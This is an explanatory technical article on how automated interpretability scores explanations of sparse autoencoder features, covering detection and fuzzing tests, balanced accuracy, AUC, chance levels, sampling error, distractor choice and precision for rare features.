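# Forced-choice scoring of feature explanations: balanced accuracy, chance levels and the choice of distractors

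## How an explanation is tested by telling activating text from other text

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. These descriptions can be wrong, so researchers also automate the checking. A language model reads a description and uses it to sort texts into those that activate the internal part and those that do not. Researchers usually report the result as balanced accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1, with guessing scoring about 0.5. They use it to compare ways of writing descriptions and ways of dividing a model into parts. The meaning of a score depends heavily on which non-activating texts were used in the test.

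### Features and explanations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers. Researchers first tried to interpret each entry in the list, called a neuron, separately, but found that most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite the list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a much larger dictionary. A feature's activation on a token is a number that is positive if the feature is part of the sum and zero if it is not. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000 features, with only dozens active on a typical token.

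Training an autoencoder produces features without names. An explanation is a short description of what activates a feature, such as "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency" (from the same study). There can be hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to explain by hand.

### From corpus to score

Paulo and colleagues first run the language model and its autoencoder on ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 30% per layer were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% were never active, so those could not be explained or tested.

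For each remaining feature, a language model called the explainer reads a set of activating passages and writes the explanation. In this study the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their activations listed underneath.

The explanation then goes to a scorer, which may be the same language model in a fresh session. The scorer reads the explanation and a new set of passages, only some of which activate the feature, and answers yes or no to whether each one does. It has no access to the feature itself, so the explanation appears to be the only basis for its answers. The researchers compare these answers with the recorded activations.

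The scorer's task can be either detection or fuzzing. In detection, the scorer is given a whole unmarked passage and predicts whether it activates the feature. The correct answer is yes if at least one token has an activation above zero (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. Under the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use, an item counts as correct only if every marked token fits.

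### One feature, two tests

Suppose a feature is active only on units of time in cooking instructions. The table shows five invented passages. The scorer receives them with the marks for fuzzing and without the marks for detection.

| Passage, with the fuzzing mark | Correct answer in detection | Correct answer in fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simmer the sauce for twenty «minutes», then add the cream. | yes | yes |
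| 2. Leave the dough for two «hours» in a warm place. | yes | yes |
| 3. Roast the «peppers» for ten minutes and peel them. | yes | no |
| 4. Our flight left three hours late because of «fog». | no | no |
| 5. She has worked at the «library» for six years. | no | no |

With the explanation "units of time in cooking instructions", a competent scorer gets everything right. Shortening the explanation to "units of time" doesn't change the fuzzing score. The scorer still accepts "minutes" and "hours" and rejects "peppers", "fog" and "library", so all five answers are right. In detection, it accepts all five passages, including the two it should reject, because the late flight and the librarian's career also involve units of time.

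Shortening the explanation to "cooking instructions" produces the opposite failure. In detection, the scorer classifies every passage correctly, because the three recipes are exactly the activating passages. In fuzzing, it has no reason to reject "peppers" in passage 3, because "peppers" belongs in a recipe at least as clearly as "minutes" does.

That last error depends on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI, the research group that introduced detection and fuzzing in July 2024, put them on inactive tokens inside activating passages, as in passage 3. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their explanations and scores, describes a fuzzing test that puts them on random tokens in non-activating passages. "Cooking instructions" would pass that test too, because every wrong mark would be outside a recipe. In EleutherAI's version, every passage would be a recipe, so the same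 explanation would barely help the scorer tell correct marks from wrong ones.

Paulo and colleagues describe such a disagreement for a real feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The feature is active mostly on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". The generated explanation was that it activates on verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. This explanation scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. The scorer identified a marked "is" as a linking verb, but without marks it rejected many of the activating sentences and accepted others that did not activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests, since a gap between the two scores helps to show whether an explanation identifies the right words or the right context.

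### From predicted strengths to yes or no

Both tests grew out of an older and more demanding one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and scored the explanations by simulation. In simulation scoring a language model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on every single token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes as

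$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted one, and the bars are averages over all tokens in all passages. Perfect prediction gives $r = 1$, and unrelated predictions give $r$ of about 0. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves $r$ unchanged, so the model can answer on any such scale, commonly 0 to 10.

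Most neurons' explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, the project covered 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. One possible reason is that many neurons stand for several concepts at once, a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

Simulation has two drawbacks that better features would not fix. It is expensive, because the model has to predict activity for every token. For 100,000 features with 100 passages each, Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation, all with Llama 70B as the scorer. Simulation can also give high scores to explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only the word "stop", the model will predict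 activity on every "stop". The correlation can still be high, because the usual test set consists of the passages with the strongest activations plus some random text, and neither is likely to contain many cases of "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

Features are sparse, so predicting their activations mostly means predicting whether they are active at all. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of the relevant passages. They argue that a crude predictor could capture most of the variance by giving zero where it expects no activity and the feature's average positive activation elsewhere. An explanation should therefore work as a yes/no classifier. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already treated an explanation as a claim that a neuron is active on all and only the strings that refer to some concept.

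How much variance an on/off predictor captures depends on how widely the positive activations vary. Chen derives the correlation for passages in which only the centre token is active, and the same algebra holds wherever the active tokens are. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of its activations on those tokens divided by their mean. A predictor that picks out exactly the active tokens then captures this share of the variance:

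$$r^2=\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}$$

For a sparse feature, $\pi$ is close to zero, so the on/off predictor captures roughly $1/(1+\kappa^2)$ of the variance. This is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and only 50% if the two are equal. So the argument holds for features whose activations are fairly even, and weakens for features that are faint on most of their passages and very strong on a few.

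Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores agreed more closely with scores from the older simulation test than detection scores did, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.44 respectively. Fuzzing is still easier than simulation. One feature, which the explainer described as active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. The simulating model had to work out which parts of an address were active, whereas the fuzzing scorer mostly had to tell marked addresses from marked ordinary words.

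### What "forced choice" can mean

Detection and fuzzing are forced-choice tests in the sense that the scorer must answer yes or no for every item. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five items at a time to save tokens, but they warn it in the fuzzing prompt that all, some or none of the items may be correct, so the answer to one item does not determine the answer to any other.

Psychologists usually reserve the term "forced choice" for a different arrangement, in which a person sees two items and knows that exactly one is the target. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites studies that use this arrangement with image-recognition networks. People look at two pictures and pick the one that strongly activates a given part of the network. In detection, a scorer that is too ready to say yes accepts too many non-activating passages. That tendency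 cancels out when the scorer chooses between two items, because only the comparison counts.

In a third arrangement, Paulo and Belrose show an evaluator four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask it to pick the odd one out without seeing an explanation. Random guessing succeeds one time in five. The format goes back to a 2009 task by Chang and colleagues, in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a list made by a topic model, a program that groups words by theme.

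### Passages, distractors and the number to report

Anyone who builds a yes/no test has to choose the activating passages, the distractors and the number to report. A distractor is an item whose correct answer is "no", either a non-activating passage or, in fuzzing, a passage with the wrong tokens marked.

Some researchers use only the passages with the strongest activations, while others sample from weak to strong. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only the strongest passages for one feature described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given passages of all strengths, it added colloquial relatives such as "buff" and "Buffy". The narrow explanation scored 0.74 in detection on passages of all strengths, and the wider one scored 0.93. A test on the strongest passages alone would probably have missed this difference.

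The choice of distractors can change a score just as much. If random sentences about football and tax replace the ones about the late flight and the librarian, "units of time" gets a perfect detection score, although neither the feature nor the explanation has changed. Most pipelines draw distractors at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder set of passages that activate another feature with a similar decoder vector. A feature's decoder vector is the vector that the autoencoder adds to its sum when the feature is active.

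Sources differ in how they calculate the score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports accuracy, the share of correct answers. Neuronpedia averages the scorer's success rates on activating and non-activating items, which is balanced accuracy. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of these two rates, which is zero if either rate is zero. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a random activating item above a random distractor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the AUC, using the scorer's odds of "Yes" over "No" as the ratings.

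| Source | Activating passages per feature | Distractors per feature | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution | 100 non-activating | accuracy |
| Neuronpedia (fuzzing) | 100, ten from each of ten quantiles | 100 non-activating, random tokens marked | balanced accuracy |
| van der Ben and colleagues (detection) | the 10 strongest | 10 random | AUC |
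| *Beyond Token Scale* | 4, each of 128 tokens | 4 inactive, each of 128 tokens | harmonic mean, times 100 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 50 across four strength bands | up to 50 random; up to 50 harder | AUC |

Published settings do not always match the runs that produced a stored score. Neuronpedia's description gives 100 passages of each kind, but the stored fuzzing items that Chen examined for GPT-2 small have 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages per feature. With that split, a scorer that marks every passage as activating gets 80% accuracy, but only 0.5 in balanced accuracy and zero under the harmonic mean.

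## What balanced accuracy measures and where chance lies

Suppose a test has $P$ activating items and $N$ distractors. The hit rate $h$ is the number of accepted activating items divided by $P$, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the number of accepted distractors divided by $N$. Balanced accuracy averages the scorer's success rates on the two kinds of item:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{h+(1-f)}{2}$$

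A scorer that answers everything correctly gets 1, and one that answers everything wrongly gets 0.

### Why uninformative answers score 0.5

If the scorer's answers don't depend on whether an item activates the feature, it answers "yes" with the same probability $p$ to activating items and to distractors, so the expected hit rate and false-alarm rate are both $p$. The expected balanced accuracy is then $(p+1-p)/2 = 0.5$ for every $p$ and for any number of items of either kind.

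This also holds for a scorer that doesn't guess randomly, such as one that says "yes" to every third item. As long as the items come in random order, on average a third of the activating items and a third of the distractors will land in those positions. A scorer that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 0.5 every time.

Unlike balanced accuracy, raw accuracy has a chance level that depends on how often the scorer answers "yes", unless $P$ and $N$ are equal. Its expected value for uninformative answers is $(Pp+N(1-p))/(P+N)$. When $P$ and $N$ are equal, raw and balanced accuracy are also equal, so the accuracies that Paulo and colleagues report, with 100 items of each kind, are balanced accuracies too.

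In the first version of its tests, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random non-activating passages as distractors. It used balanced accuracy because these numbers were unequal. The table shows what four invented scorers would get on such a test.

| Scorer | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 20) | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
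|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 20 | 0.714 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 45 | 8 | 0.814 | 0.75 |
| Strict | 30 | 2 | 0.686 | 0.75 |

The strict scorer has a lower raw accuracy than the one that always answers "yes", although it clearly distinguishes the two kinds of passage. Balanced accuracy corrects this by giving each kind half the weight. With these numbers, each missed activating passage lowers balanced accuracy by 0.01 and each false alarm lowers it by 0.025.

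Scorers that make different mistakes can have the same balanced accuracy. The lenient scorer has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the strict scorer has rates of 0.6 and 0.1, and both get 0.75. Paulo and colleagues found a similar difference between two sets of explanations. Explanations written from only the strongest activating passages were better at rejecting non-activating text, but missed more of the weakly activating passages than explanations written from passages of all strengths. The median detection scores were still close, at 0.72 and 0.74.

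### Plain accuracy in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. Its interpretability score is the plain accuracy on a detection test that mixes random controls with sequences that activate the feature at different strengths.

A scorer that always outputs "no" has an accuracy equal to the share of controls in the test set, and one that always outputs "yes" has an accuracy equal to the share of activating sequences. With equal numbers of controls and activating sequences, both would score 0.5. With ten controls for every four activating sequences, the scorer that always outputs "no" would score 0.71 and the other 0.29.

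The split between activating and non-activating sequences affects how good a given accuracy looks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average SAEBench interpretability score of 0.839 for a dictionary of about 65,000 features. With equal numbers of each, that score is 68% of the way from the best accuracy possible from always giving the same answer to a perfect score. With ten non-activating sequences to four activating ones, it is 44% of the way, and the balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.72 (if all the errors were missed activating sequences) to 0.89 (if all of them were false alarms). An accuracy from SAEBench can be compared with a balanced accuracy only if the split is known.

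### Youden's J and AUC

Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which they call Youden's J. It is balanced accuracy on another scale:

$$J=h-f=2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

Uninformative answers have an expected $J$ of 0, and perfect answers have a $J$ of 1. For values in between, suppose a scorer knows the answer for a share $J$ of the items and guesses on the rest, saying "yes" to a fraction $g$ of them. Its hit rate is $J+(1-J)g$ and its false-alarm rate is $(1-J)g$, so the difference is $J$ whatever the value of $g$. The median detection score for explanations in Paulo and colleagues' main setup was 0.74, or a $J$ of 0.48. A scorer could get this result by knowing the answer for just under half of the passages and guessing on the others. Real scorers probably don't work this way, but 0.74 is further from perfect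 than it may look.

AUC, which compares the ratings of a random activating item and a random distractor, counts ties as half. If the scorer gives only "yes" or "no", there are just two possible ratings. The activating item wins when it gets "yes" and the distractor gets "no", which happens with probability $h(1-f)$. The two items tie when they get the same answer. Therefore

$$\text{AUC}=h(1-f)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[hf+(1-h)(1-f)\right]=\frac{1+h-f}{2}$$

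This equals balanced accuracy. The two numbers differ when the scorer gives graded ratings, such as the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

A standard model of graded ratings assumes that the ratings of distractors and of activating items follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is $d'$. In the same units, a random activating item's rating minus a random distractor's rating has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Computing balanced accuracy from the same ratings requires a threshold above which a rating counts as "yes". The best threshold is halfway between the means and gives a balanced accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$.

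With $d'=1$, the AUC is 0.76 and the best balanced accuracy is 0.69. A poor threshold lowers the balanced accuracy further. With a threshold one standard deviation above the mean rating of activating examples, the hit rate is 0.16, the false-alarm rate is 0.02 and the balanced accuracy is 0.57. The AUC is still 0.76 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

An AUC from graded ratings and a balanced accuracy from yes/no answers are different measures and should not be compared directly. A low balanced accuracy may mean that the explanation is uninformative, or that the scorer is too strict or too lenient. AUC largely removes the second possibility, but it is not always higher in practice, since the ratings may come from a weaker judge. Paulo and colleagues also tested a method that needs little compute, in which a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors and rates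 the passage by the similarity of the two vectors. Its median AUC was 0.67, below the 0.74 that the much larger Llama 70B achieved in detection on the same explanations.

### Picking one item out of several

In some tests the evaluator sees $k$ items, knows that exactly one is the target and has to pick it. If the target's position is random, any method that ignores the content succeeds with probability $1/k$, so chance is 0.5 for two items and 0.2 for five.

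It is tempting to put such tests on a common scale by subtracting chance and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

For balanced accuracy this gives $J$. After rescaling, guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1 in every test, but the tests are not necessarily equally hard. The table applies the normal model with $d'=1$ to three tests in which the evaluator has the same information about every item.

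| Test | Chance | Expected score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to each item, best threshold | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Pick the activating item out of two | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Pick the activating item out of five | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

With two items, the evaluator succeeds whenever the activating item has the higher rating, so the expected score equals the AUC. Comparing two items is easier than judging one against a fixed threshold, even though chance is 0.5 in both tests. With five items, the activating one has to beat four distractors at once, and the chance that at least one of them has an unusually high rating grows with their number. The expected score for $k$ items is

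$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This falls as $k$ grows, but not in proportion to $1/k$, so no correction based on chance alone can bring the three results together.

The model also assumes that the evaluator knows what to look for. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, the evaluator first has to work out what the other four passages have in common. A score of 0.6 on that test and a balanced accuracy of 0.75 both rescale to 0.5, but the features may not be equally clear.

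### Sampling error

A score from a finite number of items will differ from the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. If the answers are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{P}+\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

If a scorer gives "yes" at random half the time on 100 items of each kind, its balanced accuracy has a standard error of $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.0025+0.0025}$, or about 0.035. About two thirds of such scores will fall between 0.465 and 0.535.

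The error matters more when researchers try several explanations and keep the best. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 items of each kind, the best of twenty uninformative explanations will score about 0.57. Chance can raise the top score much more in smaller tests, as the table shows for the item counts that EleutherAI used and those that Chen found in stored results for GPT-2 small.

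| Activating items and distractors | Standard error at chance | Expected best of twenty uninformative explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.035 | 0.57 |
| 50 and 20 | 0.066 | 0.62 |
| 20 and 5 | 0.125 | 0.73 |

The rarer kind of item contributes most of the sampling error. For the lenient scorer with 45 hits out of 50 and 8 false alarms out of 20, the standard error is 0.059, and the 20 distractors account for 87% of the variance. Adding activating passages to that test would therefore barely improve the precision of the 0.75 score.

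This kind of selection could realistically happen. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers, and EleutherAI proposes showing an explainer its earlier attempts and their scores so that it can improve on them. Both procedures will favour explanations that were lucky on the test items as well as good ones, so the final explanation needs to be scored again on fresh passages. The scorer can also add noise. Under the published settings for Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the fuzzing score described earlier, the scorer samples its answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same explanation can get different scores on the same items.

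Averages over many features are far more stable than scores for single features. Chanin ran SAEBench's interpretability test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds, and the five averages had a standard deviation of 0.004. From this he calculated that two dictionaries with one run each must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation because it accounts for the noise in both runs and the uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from only five. A gap of 0.03 between two dictionaries' averages can therefore be solid evidence, even though the same gap between two explanations of one feature can be nearly worthless.

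### Explanations that belong to another feature

The calculation above assumes that an uninformative scorer guesses at random. A more realistic comparison gives the scorer a real explanation that is unrelated to the feature. Paulo and colleagues include such a baseline, which they call a random interpretation. In a related test, they created it by shuffling the explanations across features, and they presumably did the same here.

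| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation, median | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random explanation, middle half of scores | 0.45 to 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Real explanation, median | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Real explanation, middle half of scores | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The median is as expected, but the scores vary more than independent guessing would explain. With 100 items of each kind, guessing would put the middle half of the scores between about 0.48 and 0.52. For fuzzing, the middle half covers a range two and a half times as wide. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.09, compared with 0.035 for guessing.

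A wrong explanation can score far from 0.5, probably because it still carries information. For example, the feature for units of time in cooking instructions might be paired with "food and drink", an explanation that belongs to some other feature. In detection, the scorer will accept the recipes and reject most random text, so the score will be close to 1. If a feature that is active on computer code is paired with "narrative prose", the scorer will reject the code and accept some of the random passages, so the score will be below 0.5. The activating passages of one feature resemble each other, so a wrong explanation tends to fit many of them or hardly any. These errors roughly cancel across many pairs of features and explanations, which keeps the median near 0.5, but they don't cancel within a pair, even with more passages.

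Very specific explanations would produce a narrower spread of scores than coin-tossing. A scorer given "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" will reject nearly everything, so its true and false positive rates will both be close to zero and its score close to 0.5. The wide range therefore suggests that many explanations are broad enough to fit a lot of unrelated text. Paulo and colleagues print some broad explanations, such as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects".

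Dependence between the scorer's answers cannot explain the spread by itself. The scorer judges five items in one prompt, so its answers may depend on each other. It might, for example, answer "yes" to everything in one batch and "no" to everything in the next. But if the items are in random order, the number of activating items among those that get a "yes" follows the same distribution however the "yes" answers are grouped. The grouping would matter only if whole batches contained items of one kind.

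For a single feature, 0.5 plus a margin for sampling error is too low a threshold. A score of 0.57 is two standard errors above 0.5, but about a quarter of random explanations score at least that high in fuzzing. If their scores are normally distributed, an explanation has to score about 0.66 to beat 95% of them. More than a quarter of the real explanations score below that in detection. Some of these may still be partly right, but their scores are not enough to show it.

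Paulo and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure, involving a feature that is active on descriptions of food and leftovers. Given a random sample of activating passages, the explainer produced a vague description of words found near prepositions and articles. This explanation scored 0.54 in detection and 0.57 in fuzzing, about as well as an unrelated explanation would. An explanation written from the most strongly activating passages mentioned the food and scored 0.89 on both tests.

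Random explanations are still a fairly lenient baseline, because a rule that ignores the explanation and answers from how the item was built may score much higher.

### Rare features

Balanced accuracy depends only on the two rates, so it doesn't change with how rare the feature is. A test can therefore include many activating passages, even though a random sample of text would contain almost none. But the number of wrong matches an explanation produces in ordinary text does depend on the feature's rarity.

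Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of activating passages and 10% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Suppose also that the feature is active in one passage in 1,000. Out of a million passages, 1,000 activate the feature and the scorer accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 99,900 of the 999,000 that do not. Fewer than 1% of the accepted passages are activating. This share is the precision of the explanation. If the feature is active in a share $\pi$ of passages, then

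$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a frequency of one in 1,000 is not extreme. In the next table, the hit rate stays at 0.9 and the frequency at one in 1,000, and only the false-alarm rate falls.

| False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 8% |
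| 0.001 | 0.950 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.950 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, precision rises from 8% to 90%, while balanced accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. A test of the usual size cannot measure a change that small. Even if the scorer makes no false alarms on 100 random distractors, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). At a frequency of one in 1,000, precision would then be only about 3%.

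Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A description that fits 90% of a feature's passages and 10% of other text is a reasonable start for someone who wants a rough idea of the feature's topic. But it is badly misleading as a statement of when the feature is active, because the feature is inactive in 99 out of 100 texts that match. Some of the errors may come from the scorer, which can misapply a good explanation. Paulo and colleagues scored the same explanations with three models, and the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with Llama 70B but 0.70 with the smaller Llama 8B.

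### Balanced accuracy and its rivals

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares balanced accuracy with 17 other metrics for scoring explanations. It describes every evaluation with two lists of numbers. One list records how active a unit is on each input in a dataset, where a unit is a neuron, a feature or any other part of a network that produces one number per input. The other records whether the concept named in the explanation is present in each input. Each metric is a formula for how well the two lists agree.

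Two tests check each metric by damaging a correct explanation. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until their number doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A fall counts only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes a test if its score falls for more than 90% of units. The tests covered real units from vision and language models and idealised units that match a concept perfectly.

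A separate experiment used units whose function is already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. It measured how consistently each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. The table shows some of the results for real units.

| Metric | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Ranking of known explanations |
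|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% of units | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Raw accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Hit rate alone | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs only | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, passes both tests, and so does correlation over the whole dataset. Correlation fails when it is calculated on a mix of random inputs and those that activate the feature most strongly, as researchers usually do in simulation scoring. Balanced accuracy reliably detects explanations that are too narrow, but often fails to detect ones that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on it alone.

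The reason for the failure is the same as in the rare-feature calculation. Take a perfect explanation of a unit that is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs. Doubling the number of labels adds false alarms on another share $\gamma$ of inputs, all of them among the $1-\gamma$ on which the unit is inactive. The false-alarm rate rises from 0 to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that:

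$$\Delta=-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Adding one false positive for every true positive to a perfect set of labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 for a unit that is active on 10% of inputs, and by a negligible 0.0005 for a unit that is active on one in 1,000. In both cases, precision drops from 1 to 0.5 and F1 falls by a third. Deleting half of the positive labels from the perfect set instead halves the hit rate and lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25, however often the unit is active.

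Random extra labels are an artificial kind of overbreadth, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a more natural one. For 1,000 output neurons that each recognise one category of image, they replaced the correct category with the next broader one in a dictionary of word meanings. Balanced accuracy still fails this test, and they describe the outcome as essentially identical to that of the random test. However, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random, probably because a broader category can contain many more than twice as many images. Balanced accuracy can therefore detect some explanations that are too broad, but only when the excess is large compared with the frequency of the feature.

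Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 would not solve this problem in the tests that researchers run on sparse autoencoders. F1 passes the extra labels test when calculated on data in which the unit activates at its true rate, but most tests of features use similar numbers of activating and non-activating items. If a test has 100 of each and the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, doubling the number of passages that a perfect explanation matches adds only 0.1 false alarms on average. F1 then falls by 0.0005, the same as balanced accuracy, and in nine tests out of ten the scorer's answers don't change.

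Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample activating inputs if they correct for it afterwards. The formula for precision makes this correction by using the real frequency of activating inputs, but it also needs an accurate false-alarm rate. To see even ten false alarms at a rate of one in 1,000, a test needs about 10,000 random distractors per feature. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for detection, that would cost about $59,000 for 100,000 features, a hundred times as much as a test with 100 passages per feature.

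Balanced accuracy is also worth keeping because its chance level is 0.5 in every test. By contrast, the F1 of a scorer that always outputs "yes" is 0.67 when the two kinds of item are equally common and 0.002 when one item in 1,000 is activating. Balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on an estimate of the feature's frequency, which can vary a lot between collections of text. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary of 131,000 features, the share of rarely active ones halved when they replaced their usual sample of web text with a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data. Such a difference in frequency could by itself give the same explanation a different precision on each collection.

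On units with a known function, balanced accuracy also did almost as well as F1, scoring 0.80 against 0.81. Most of those units were output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that units inside a network may behave differently. Correlation did better than both, but it requires the strength of each activation and a sample that reflects how rarely the unit activates.

If papers reported the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside balanced accuracy, with the number of items of each kind, readers could recover much of the information that balanced accuracy leaves out. They could see whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad, calculate the sampling error, and roughly estimate precision for any frequency they think realistic. The false-alarm rate would still apply only to the kind of distractor used in the test.

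## The case for random distractors

A given feature is inactive on nearly all text. If it is active in one passage in 1,000, a good explanation has to rule out the other 999, and a random sample of those contains each kind of text in roughly its usual proportion. The false-alarm rate on that sample therefore estimates how often the explanation wrongly fits ordinary text. Calculating precision, for example, requires this rate. Hand-picked or look-alike passages don't provide the same estimate, because the false-alarm rate on them depends on how someone chose them.

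Random distractors are also easy to get. Nobody has to decide what counts as similar to a feature, and the same procedure works for every feature in every dictionary. Recording activations on ten million tokens yields 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. If a feature is active in one in 1,000 of those passages, more than 312,000 remain to choose from.

Paulo and colleagues also use this rarity to argue that an explanation should work as a yes/no classifier, and their detection test uses only random non-activating passages as distractors. Detection scores separate good features from bad ones, at least on average. An untrained autoencoder, whose features are random directions, got median scores of 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained one. Neurons of the same model scored 0.62 and 0.59, even when only the 32 most active neurons on each token counted as active.

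### What the scorer is told

In the main experiments, Paulo and colleagues tested just over 500 features on 200 passages each, half of which activated the feature. They shuffled the passages and showed them to the scorer five at a time, so each test took 40 prompts per feature.

The detection prompt describes the scorer as an "intelligent and meticulous linguistics researcher". It presents the explanation as a feature of text, such as "male pronouns", and asks which of the five passages have that feature. The scorer must reply with only a list of five ones and zeros. The prompt does not mention a neural network or activations, so the scorer only has to judge whether a description fits a passage. Language models are good at this, but an explanation of what a feature makes the model write next gives the scorer little help in judging the passages.

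The prompt also contains worked examples, and in one of them the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard, which are different positions, but rejects one about a defensive end. The corresponding example for fuzzing accepts "running backs" as a correct mark. A scorer that follows these examples may accept passages that fit only the general part of an explanation. This leniency does little harm with random distractors, because few random passages mention football at all.

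### Errors that share a prompt

Putting five passages in one prompt saves money because the instructions and worked examples appear once for all five. Detection needs roughly 17,000 input tokens for 100 passages, of which 11,900 are repeated instructions and examples. With one passage per prompt, the total would be about 65,000.

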